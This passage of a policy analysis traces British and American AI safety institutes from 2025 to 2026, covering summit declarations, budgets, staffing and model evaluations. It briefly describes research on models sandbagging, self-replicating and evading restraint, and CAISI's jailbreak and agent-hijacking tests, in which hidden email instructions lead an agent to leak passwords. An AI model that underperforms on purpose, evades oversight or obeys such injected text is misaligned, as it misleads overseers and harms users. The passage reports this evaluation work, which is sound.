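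ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsements when the meeting closed. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counted 89 countries and the EU. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on the Indian government information site Vikaspedia, gives a total of 91 countries and international organisations. The differences probably reflect late additions and different ways of counting international bodies.

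The United States, Britain and China all signed. The Trump administration had not signed in Paris, but it probably conceded little by signing this time, because the declaration emphasised growth and respect for national sovereignty, and its voluntary principles did not oblige the United States to regulate anybody. Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its complaint a year earlier that the Paris declaration lacked clarity about global governance, since voluntary principles offer little of it. Ministers may have thought the theme of secure and trusted AI dealt with their other complaint, about national security.

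| Meeting | Stated aims | Language about risk | Main commitments | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Understand the risks of frontier AI and cooperate on safety | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Support for a scientific report; a separate statement on testing by governments | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, Britain and China |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | "Severe risks" from chemical or biological weapons and from models that evade oversight | Work on shared thresholds; a network of institutes; safety frameworks from 16 companies | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU. The US and Britain signed both texts, China neither |
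| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Wide access, sustainability and inclusive governance | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI; risks to information integrity; no catastrophic risk | A public-interest AI platform; observatories for work and energy | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission on the Canadian list, including China but not the US or Britain |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Shared benefits, growth and development | Secure and trusted AI as one of seven themes; no theme for catastrophic risk | Voluntary principles | 88 to 91 countries and organisations, depending on the count, including the US, Britain and China |

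The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the promises about frontier models became vaguer. Few of the newer participants have a company that could build such a model. Their governments could do little to control the most dangerous systems, but they had much to gain from foreign investment, training and cheaper computing. Their priorities would have shifted the agenda away from catastrophic risk even if the United States and China had not been competing.

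After Paris, some European officials told CSIS they were thinking of asking for an end to the summits so that governments could focus on bodies such as the UN scientific panel. The summits have continued, and Switzerland is expected to host the next one in Geneva in 2027.

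## Britain from 2025: the renamed institute and its work

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in July 2024, renamed the AI Safety Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He promised its work would not change. But on the same day he gave it a new team, ruled out some subjects and announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow. His promise can now be checked against nearly two years of budgets, appointments and research.

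### What Kyle dropped, added and kept

The renamed institute no longer covered bias or freedom of speech. In the UK government's press release for the renaming, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers said it would concentrate on the most serious risks instead. This narrowed the remit, at least formally, because the 2023 founding paper had listed bias among the harms to examine. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle told the Commons science committee that other teams in his department were dealing with these matters, for example through a scheme to support work against discrimination by AI systems. He may also have had an American audience in mind, since Vance had promised in Paris three days before the renaming to keep AI free from ideological bias and censorship.

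Kyle added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. One of its subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse, and the institute would also look at fraud. The turn to "security" was therefore partly about policing serious crimes, rather than the catastrophic risks that scientists had warned about in 2023.

The renamed institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess the risks of frontier AI. In his letter to the committee, Kyle wrote as if this work had already begun, and described its subject more broadly as the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI. Dual-use capabilities have both civilian and military applications, so the results could show what Britain's own forces might gain from AI as well as what an enemy's forces might gain. The same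 was true of the American tests of conventional military capabilities.

Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open (with weights anyone can download) or closed. In his written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he praised American companies for taking security risks seriously and said Britain needed to scrutinise everyone's models. He did not name China, though Chinese firms make many of the leading open models.

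The press release described the dangers of people misusing AI but did not mention systems escaping human control. Ten days later, Kyle included that risk in both the letter and the written statement. He cited Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves". He told Parliament that the institute would be "critical to this mission". Kyle probably did not want to end research on loss of control, since he reminded Parliament of the risk himself.

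Kyle ends the statement by calling on the democratic world to rally together "to maintain our leadership in AI". He was seeking AI advantage for a group of allies rather than for Britain alone, and he did so while explaining the institute's purpose. His reasons were mostly democratic values and prosperity, although he added that leadership would also keep people safe.

### The plan for national capability

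By then the government had a separate programme for AI growth. Kyle had asked Matt Clifford in July 2024 to write an AI Opportunities Action Plan, and the plan came out on 13 January 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). Kyle commissioned it more than three months before Trump won the American election, so it did not begin as a response to the new administration.

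Clifford made 50 recommendations in DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). A&O Shearman's *Government announces new AI Opportunities Action Plan* summarises his goals as investing in the foundations of AI, pushing for its adoption across the economy, and making Britain "an AI maker, not an AI taker". The last part of the plan is titled "Secure our future with homegrown AI".

Ministers accepted most of the recommendations. In their response, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, they promised to expand Britain's sovereign computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, and said it needed this to "keep pace". Whittaker, in *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan and government response published*, quotes a more ambitious aim, to make Britain an "AI superpower". Conservative ministers had promised the same in 2021, before the public warnings, and Labour revived that ambition.

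Clifford had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit and had issued his own public warning in 2023. He had been an investor in start-ups before he advised Sunak, and he probably believed throughout that AI was dangerous and that Britain needed its own, rather than coming to the second view because of the first. Ben Buchanan held a similar pair of views in Washington.

The agreement with Anthropic came from the government's new Sovereign AI unit, set up to build national capability, rather than from the institute. The two sides would share ideas on using AI in public services and scientific research, and ministers wanted similar agreements with other companies. The government was now seeking agreements with the firms whose models the institute tested, so it had a reason not to embarrass them.

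The arrangement may also have helped the institute. Its director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that the government's broader agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all included commitments to work with the institute. The institute also kept finding faults. By May 2026 it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Anthropic's Claude, according to a *New York Times* report carried in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

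### Money and staff

The institute's budget was £66 million in the financial year 2025–26, and the technology department planned to give it £60 million a year after that until 2029–30 (DSIT, 2025). The planned cut was about 9% before inflation, although officials said the money was enough to maintain current operations. Sunak had promised steady funding until the end of the decade, and the next government more or less provided it.

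The institute's four-year total of £240 million was part of the £2 billion that the government set aside to carry out Clifford's plan, which also included up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI unit, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. UKRI, the government's research funding body, committed another £1.6 billion to AI over the same four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. In the budget, the institute was therefore one of the smaller parts of the growth programme. This is weak evidence of redirection, because the staff could do the same work under a new budget heading.

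In October 2026 the balance of new money shifted towards AI security. John Healey, the chancellor, announced an additional £120 million for the institute, increasing its four-year plan by half, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). In *Budget Bytes*, techUK, a trade body for technology firms, counted more than £415 million for AI security in that autumn's Budget and £140 million for sovereign AI.

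Much of the security money was for defending computer networks and detecting biological threats, but some of it addressed loss of control. Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and do something nobody authorised.

In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimated that the institute had almost six times the funding of CAISI, its American counterpart, and more than three times the staff. Transformer is a news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, but official figures support its funding estimate. The article puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million for the year, including half of a two-year loan, and the institute's £66 million was worth about $88 million. If the institute instead spent the £60 million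 planned for 2026–27, the ratio would be a little over five.

The gap looks wider in later figures. Mint's *The UK has already built the watchdog*, an opinion article from September 2026, compares £66 million with $10 million, a ratio of nearly nine to one. This comparison leaves out the American loan. Healey's extra money came a month later. The Treasury gave it as a single sum, so its effect on the yearly budget depends on how quickly the institute spends it.

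The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, while the *New York Times* counted roughly 100 employees in all. Its funding and staff seem to have made a practical difference. Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in documents published with new models in 2026, credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

### Research on loss of control

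When Kyle renamed the institute, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* said that "AI Safety Is Dead" and predicted that the institute would devote itself to cyber threats. The institute did much work on cyber attacks, but it also kept studying the dangers that had most worried safety advocates.

By the end of 2025 the institute's staff had tested more than 30 advanced models. According to Beaumont, that year they built a test for early signs of self-replication, a model's ability to make and run copies of itself. They also tried out ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities by doing badly on purpose. Sandbagging matters for misuse as well as for loss of control, because a test for weapons knowledge will give false reassurance if a model can hide its knowledge of nerve agents.

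In mid-2026 the institute still listed alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas. Alignment research is about how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Control research is about how to supervise a system that may not have learned those intentions. The work on autonomy covers whether models can do AI research themselves, copy themselves, manipulate people and evade attempts to restrain them. Most of these topics were in the founding paper of 2023.

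Kyle's narrower remit excluded bias, but the institute's staff still studied some social questions as well as weapons and crime. The institute published a study in *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants, of how AI systems persuade people, and it continued to study how society could become more resilient as AI spreads.

The strongest sign that the institute remained interested in loss of control is the Alignment Project, a grant programme it announced in the summer of 2025. By February 2026 the programme had £27 million and had made its first awards, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a smaller fund, of £5 million, for work on misuse and on protecting critical systems. If the institute had replaced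 its interest in loss of control with "security", we would expect the larger sum to have gone to misuse.

Ministers justified the alignment funding partly on economic grounds. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called lack of trust one of the biggest barriers to adopting AI and said that alignment research tackled it "head-on". OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund. People worried about catastrophe had wanted this research for years. A growth ministry and a leading AI company were now funding it, partly for different reasons.

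The institute's work on misuse mostly followed its original method. The *New York Times* watched four experts use a program to send a chatbot thousands of automated questions, which got it to explain how to make anthrax at home. The testers report such failures to the chatbot's developer, which tries to fix them. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, a model the company had withheld from the public because it feared the model would help hackers. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

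The AI Security Institute also carried out Kyle's instruction to examine models from everywhere. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Both models are Chinese, so a minister could use the result to judge how far ahead American firms are. The institute published the figures publicly, so a hospital's security team could also use them to estimate how soon criminals will have free access to a dangerous ability.

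### Ties to defence and intelligence

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected on the day of the renaming that the partnership with the defence laboratory was a move towards using frontier AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Khlaaf pointed out that attackers can exploit weaknesses in such models and may be able to extract sensitive training data. She feared that superficial tests "under the banner of security" would lead to these systems being declared safe before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, separate from industry partnerships.

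Khlaaf thought the institute might examine the right risks badly and thereby help the government buy unreliable weapons and spying tools, which is a different charge from the complaint that it abandoned safety. Beaumont's review of 2025 lists exercises with national-security partners to prepare for new AI abilities, but no evaluation of a model for military purchase. Such an evaluation could well be secret, so its absence from a public review doesn't show that none took place. Khlaaf's worry about industry has clearer support, because the institute still depends on companies for access and now shares a research fund with some of them.

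Beaumont, who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, became interim director in autumn 2025. His appointment looked like further evidence of a change. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw it as a step towards defence "and away from safety". According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, it appeared to cement the focus on national security and would probably strengthen ties with the intelligence agencies.

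The prediction about intelligence ties is plausible, though GCHQ had been close to the institute from the start, since GCHQ's director had advised the taskforce in 2023. The prediction about safety proved wrong, as the first alignment grants went out while Beaumont was in charge. In August 2026 he returned to GCHQ, and his successor was Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped establish the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

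### Safety staff with growth jobs

Better evidence of redirection is that two senior people took on work to promote economic growth. In August 2025 Oliver Ilott, the institute's founding director, became the technology department's interim director general for AI. He was responsible for both "AI opportunities" and the institute, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*.

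That same month Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, became the prime minister's AI adviser. She replaced Clifford and split her time between the two jobs (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Her brief was to make Britain the leading nation in helping to "unlock the benefits and prepare for the impacts" of very powerful AI (the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*).

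Leung left both posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Narayan thanked her for building the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government had chosen for data centres. The government had gained a capable official through its safety programme and then used some of her time to attract industry. This matches the definition of redirection, though it involved only part of one person's time.

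Her promotion could also suggest that Keir Starmer wanted more than growth, since he could have chosen another investor. Choosing Leung gave someone who worked daily on the dangers of AI a regular place in Downing Street, and he may have heard more about those dangers as a result. Nobody has published the advice she gave him.

### The institute warns a prime minister

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and abolished the technology department. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in public services. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce to open up opportunities for growth.

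Ian Hogarth, who still chaired the institute, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, and Clifford called the decision "a big mistake". Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports both remarks, and also that the Cabinet Office would share control of the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund with the new business department. The people who tested models and some of the people who invested in British AI would now work under the same minister. But the institute had shared a department with the capability programme since 2023, so sharing a minister did not by itself change the institute's purpose.

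On 29 November 2026 the institute sent Burnham a letter about loss of control, signed by de Zoete and Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). It focused on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. They wrote that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months" because companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. They also said there was no reliable evidence that existing safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

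Burnham told a parliamentary committee about the letter the next day and had the institute publish it. He wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when Britain led it in 2027. Under his proposals, people would be able to tell when an AI system was going wrong and step in, developers would report risks and incidents, and independent experts would check how developers managed the dangers. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

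Burnham's response is hard to reconcile with the idea that warnings about AI risk make leaders want to get ahead in AI. His own officials had warned him directly that AI might soon escape control. If the idea were right, he might have asked for a British frontier model or kept the institute's methods for British use. Instead he asked for an international agreement, as Sunak had in 2023, and offered to share the methods. He did set up a cabinet committee to pursue the opportunities of AI as well as manage its risks. Britain may also gain influence over shared rules by hosting the negotiations, but that is a different aim from leading in the technology.

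The institute became more prominent but gained no new powers. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) had described it in October as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder. After the institute's letter, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent tests, but he still did not announce a requirement to accept the tests.

### Where Britain pursued advantage

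Most of Britain's pursuit of advantage took place outside the institute. The Sovereign AI unit invested in companies, the ministry bought computing power, and local growth zones competed for data centres. Ministers inherited the capability work that Sunak had left in the ministry in 2023, expanded it and gave it a plan. The institute's staff kept testing models and studying how to control them, on a budget that held steady and later grew. The main test for redirection is whether the same people came to use the same methods for a new aim. Evidence of this is limited to the part-time service of a few leaders and some work with defence and intelligence agencies for purposes that are partly secret.

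Displacement describes what ministers talked about in 2025 better than what they funded. Their speeches came to focus on growth, and Labour had commissioned its plan for economic reasons within weeks of taking office. But displacement would predict a large drop in safety work, and that work did not shrink much and was growing again by late 2026.

One piece of evidence from that autumn supports the stimulus explanation. Defending the Budget package, the minister Narayan listed cyber attacks and biological risks and argued that Britain should therefore build "more of the critical technology our security depends on". He wanted to avoid relying entirely on foreign suppliers, which is a more modest aim than outdoing them. He also spoke nearly two years after Clifford had recommended homegrown AI for the sake of growth. The warnings may have given British ministers another argument for a programme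 they already had.

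## The United States from January 2025 to spring 2026: the recast institute

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. According to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, he did so in section 2(ggg) of another order. The section number suggests that he was revoking his predecessor's policies generally, with AI as one item among dozens. The revocation also ended the reporting rules for large models. US AISI stayed open, although much of its work had come from Biden's order.

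Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He did not mention weapons, extinction or loss of control, and the only fault he found with AI systems was that they might contain "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In his 2019 order, four years before the warnings, he had also used the verbs "sustain and enhance" about American leadership and given much the same reasons, which counts against the idea that the warnings stimulated this policy.

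The order told three White House advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of dominance. It gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan. It did not name the institute, which was one of many things under review. In a later order, Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

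### A doubtful start

At first the institute seemed more likely to lose its staff than to gain a new purpose. In February, Axios (2025) reported that the administration was targeting it in mass firings of probationary employees, mostly recent recruits with little job protection. Most of the institute's staff were probationary because the institute was so new. The administration was firing probationary employees across the government, so this alone does not prove hostility to AI safety, but the institute's staff had also not been invited to the Paris summit.

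Fortune (2025) pointed out that gutting the institute would seem at odds with Howard Lutnick's praise for NIST and its AI work at his confirmation hearing as commerce secretary. Lutnick and the officials cutting staff may have wanted different things. In any case, an administration that already planned to use the institute against China is unlikely to have started by dismissing the people who knew how to test models.

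In March journalists reported that NIST had removed "AI safety" from its instructions to the institute's research partners. Such a change would matter more than a new name because the instructions guide what researchers work on, though it would not prove that any of them stopped a project. In May 2026 NIST openly took "Safety" out of the name of the partners' consortium. NIST said the group would focus on "AI innovation and adoption", with six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI. According to The National (2026), NIST said it had reoriented the consortium to help carry out Trump's action plan.

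### Lutnick's list

On 3 June 2025, Lutnick announced that the institute would stay inside NIST as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for it. None includes the word "safety", which had appeared in all three goals the institute set itself a year earlier. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* gives those goals as advancing the science of AI safety, spreading its practices, and supporting institutions and coordination around it. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 later added specific tests to these goals.

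| Subject | The institute by the end of 2024 | Lutnick's list, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing companies' models | Voluntary, before and after release | Kept, still voluntary |
| Cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Required tests | Kept, as examples of "demonstrable risks" |
| Dealing with AI companies | Government's main contact for voluntary tests | Kept, and extended to joint research |
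| Autonomous malicious behaviour; models that build dangerous models | Required tests | Not listed |
| Discrimination, privacy, free expression | Tests "as appropriate" | Not listed |
| Rivals' models | Not among its three goals | Their abilities, flaws, adoption abroad and possible foreign influence |
| International standards | Help to develop them | Ensure American "dominance" of them |
| Foreign governments | Cooperate with other safety institutes | Guard against their "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

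Lutnick kept the weapons tests but left out loss of control, which Biden's officials had listed beside them. He may have meant to exclude it by asking for "demonstrable" risks. A tester can show today that a model helps someone break into a network, but most fears about loss of control concern systems that nobody has built yet. But he introduced his examples with "such as", so CAISI's staff could still have studied loss of control. The closest item on his list, a search for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", applied only to adversaries' systems. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that lets an outsider control a system, so the worry was that Beijing might have tampered with a model, rather than that a model might act on its own.

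The additions go well beyond testing. Resisting foreign regulation is a job for diplomats or trade negotiators, and it gives whoever does it a reason to play down faults in American models. Lutnick also wanted CAISI to work regularly with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had issued the chip controls of 2022. Measuring how far Chinese models lag behind American ones could help the bureau judge whether its controls were working, though Lutnick did not mention this use.

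Some of this had precedents. Trump had asked NIST in 2019 to plan for American leadership in standards, and Raimondo had linked the institute to national leadership when she founded it. But she had presented leadership as compatible with restraint, and her institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic referred often to safety. NIST quoted the institute's director at the time, Elizabeth Kelly, as saying that "Safety is essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation." Lutnick, by contrast, presented the old institute's standards as limits on innovators.

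### A plan to win a race

The White House published its AI action plan, "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025. Its three pillars were innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (House Science Committee, 2026). *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) described the plan's aim as American supremacy in a race with China.

At the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump says that AI could "reshape the global balance of power" and that competitors are racing to exploit it, so the United States must have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He treats AI's power as a reason to lead, which is closer to the stimulus reading than anything in his January order. But a technology can shift the balance of power without threatening human extinction, and Schmidt and Work had made the same case to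 Congress in 2021.

In its AI Action Plan, the White House kept part of what the warnings had said but rejected most of the policies that had followed from them. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) quotes the White House as accepting that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including through cyber attacks. The White House made CAISI responsible for leading tests of such risks, and told regulators to consider using tests when they applied existing law to AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

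Policy on data centres changed more slowly than policy on safety. Trump left Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure in force for six months and replaced it on the day he published the plan. Both presidents wanted more computing power in the United States.

### Measuring Chinese models

The White House had also told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them. The first evaluation, published on 30 September 2025, covered DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring models. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

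According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model did about as well as DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost on average. In a security test using a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

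CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. An agent sorting someone's inbox, for example, might follow instructions hidden in an email and send out the owner's passwords. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on the American frontier models.

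This test is good evidence of redirection. CAISI's staff had earlier tried to improve the method using an American model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which NIST says they put in simulated settings such as an office and a bank. By September they were using the same kind of test to rank a rival's products below American ones. The older purpose continued as well, since NIST later published more research on hijacking and mentioned the DeepSeek result as one finding among others.

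In December CAISI published a shorter evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when it was questioned in Chinese, but only 7% in English. CAISI also compared downloads, which measure whether a model is winning customers but not whether it is dangerous. In its first month Kimi had less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss, an American model that is also free to download.

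CAISI was more explicit about its method when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It assigned each model an ability, θ, and each benchmark task a difficulty, δ, and modeled the chance that the model solves the task as σ(θ − δ), where σ converts the difference into a probability that is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI estimated abilities for 35 models from 16 benchmarks and put them on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

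CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 looked level with American models only two months old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) says that CAISI had fixed its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. The gap also varied a lot by subject. DeepSeek tied with GPT-5.5 at 96% on one mathematics competition, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% at rewriting programs in a different programming language.

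### The charge of industrial policy

Lutnick openly used the first report for political purposes, announcing that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) highlighted the use of "adversary AI" to describe Chinese models.

Eric Hartford, who builds AI models with their restrictions removed, called CAISI's report on DeepSeek "a political hit piece disguised as science". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he complained that CAISI spoke of risks to national security although it had found no backdoor or spyware. He also thought the report had blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to servers in China, and downloading the model to run at home, which sends nothing. A company reading Lutnick's warning would not learn which of these was dangerous.

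Hartford's other complaints are weaker. He said CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but it had included gpt-oss. He also objected to private benchmarks because outsiders cannot check them. That is true, but developers can inflate their scores on public benchmarks by training their models on them. Hartford accepted that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak, and attributed this to lower spending on safety training.

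CAISI's later findings also count against the idea that it skewed its results to favor American firms. It reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. NIST assessed GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, as "probably more robust" against hijacking than other open models. UK AISI, which had no role in promoting American industry, found a lag on cyber tasks somewhat shorter than the eight-month overall lag that CAISI reported.

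The measurements were therefore probably sound, but they still served competition, because the White House had chosen the subject and a cabinet secretary used the results as an advertisement. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, later praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese and American models, and said in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) that its findings helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. Yet an advocate worried only about catastrophe would have wanted some of the same tests, because a model that anyone can download and that answers most malicious requests is dangerous whoever made it.

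### Five companies and more than forty tests

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's instructions and the action plan. The tests remained voluntary, but as Tom's Hardware pointed out, every major American developer of frontier models was now taking part, up from two when Biden left office.

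According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. This is a running total, so it may include tests done under Biden. It is far larger than the number of reports on Chinese models, which suggests the public comparisons with China were a small part of CAISI's work.

Companies often gave CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need these versions to learn what a model can do, because they learn little about what it knows if it refuses every question about viruses. Officials from other agencies could join the tests through TRAINS, the taskforce that Biden's institute had set up, and the agreements allowed for testing on classified systems. NIST said the results should give the government a clear understanding of AI's capabilities and of "the state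 of international AI competition". The stated purpose of the 2024 agreements had been to evaluate capabilities and safety risks and to find ways to reduce those risks.

Tom's Hardware judged that the institute's core function had "remained largely the same" despite the change in rhetoric. This was true of the main dangers it tested for and how companies gave it access. But the results had a new audience, and tests of autonomous behaviour had dropped off the official list.

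In early 2026, CAISI also started an initiative on standards for AI agents and worked with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate systems without exposing confidential data, according to Edwards (2026) in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. It continued joint work with UK AISI, according to NIST, so Lutnick's instruction to resist foreign regulation had not ended cooperation with foreign testers.

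### Four days in charge

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Officials pushed him out after four days. By then he had moved across the country and given up his shares in Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware. The site cites a *Washington Post* report that White House officials were worried about his ties to the company.

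The department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still being onboarded when the department selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to "move in a different direction". Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A spokesman said Fall would help ensure that America "leads the world in evaluating frontier AI models", which treated safety testing as a competition. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned after three months.

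At the time, Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration because it had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI without restrictions. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Burns's removal seems to have resulted from that dispute rather than from a decision against safety research, since officials who objected to his field would not have picked him. It may still have weakened CAISI by discouraging people from leaving the leading AI companies for government jobs, because few people outside those companies know how to test their newest models.

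### An office without a law

The White House could easily change CAISI's purpose and its director because Congress had never established it in law. Biden's officials had created the institute on executive authority, and Lutnick rewrote its tasks on the same authority. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the new name but said lawmakers now had to give CAISI "sufficient resources and authority", according to MacKenzie.

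In February 2026 the Republican Todd Young and the Democrat Maria Cantwell reintroduced a Senate bill to authorise CAISI to develop voluntary standards, which Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) described as an attempt to cement American leadership. FedScoop reported that a draft House bill would have allowed CAISI $100 million a year for three years, more than six times its estimated funding in 2026. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more money, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

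None of these measures was law by the end of spring. On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced another bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, whose stated purpose was to "ensure continued United States leadership" in developing and evaluating AI, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Roll Call (2026) reported that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who had promoted such legislation, admitted that nobody could yet say how much money CAISI needed. Such a law would protect CAISI from abolition but also make American leadership one of its legal purposes.

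### An inherited office and a new policy

In part, Trump's officials redirected existing work. They inherited agreements with two companies, a taskforce that included the defence agencies, and methods for testing models. Within eight months they had used some of those methods to test Chinese products, and the commerce secretary was using the results to promote American ones. The office they inherited might not have existed without the warnings of 2023.

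But the institute's new purpose came from a government-wide policy, under which Trump ordered every relevant agency to remove obstacles to dominance. If US AISI had never existed, he could have given the evaluations of Chinese models to another part of NIST, which would have taken longer to do them well. The warnings probably saved him time, but nothing in his orders suggests that they gave him the goal of dominance. His officials were also ready to fire much of the institute's staff in February 2025, so they probably had no plan to take it over.

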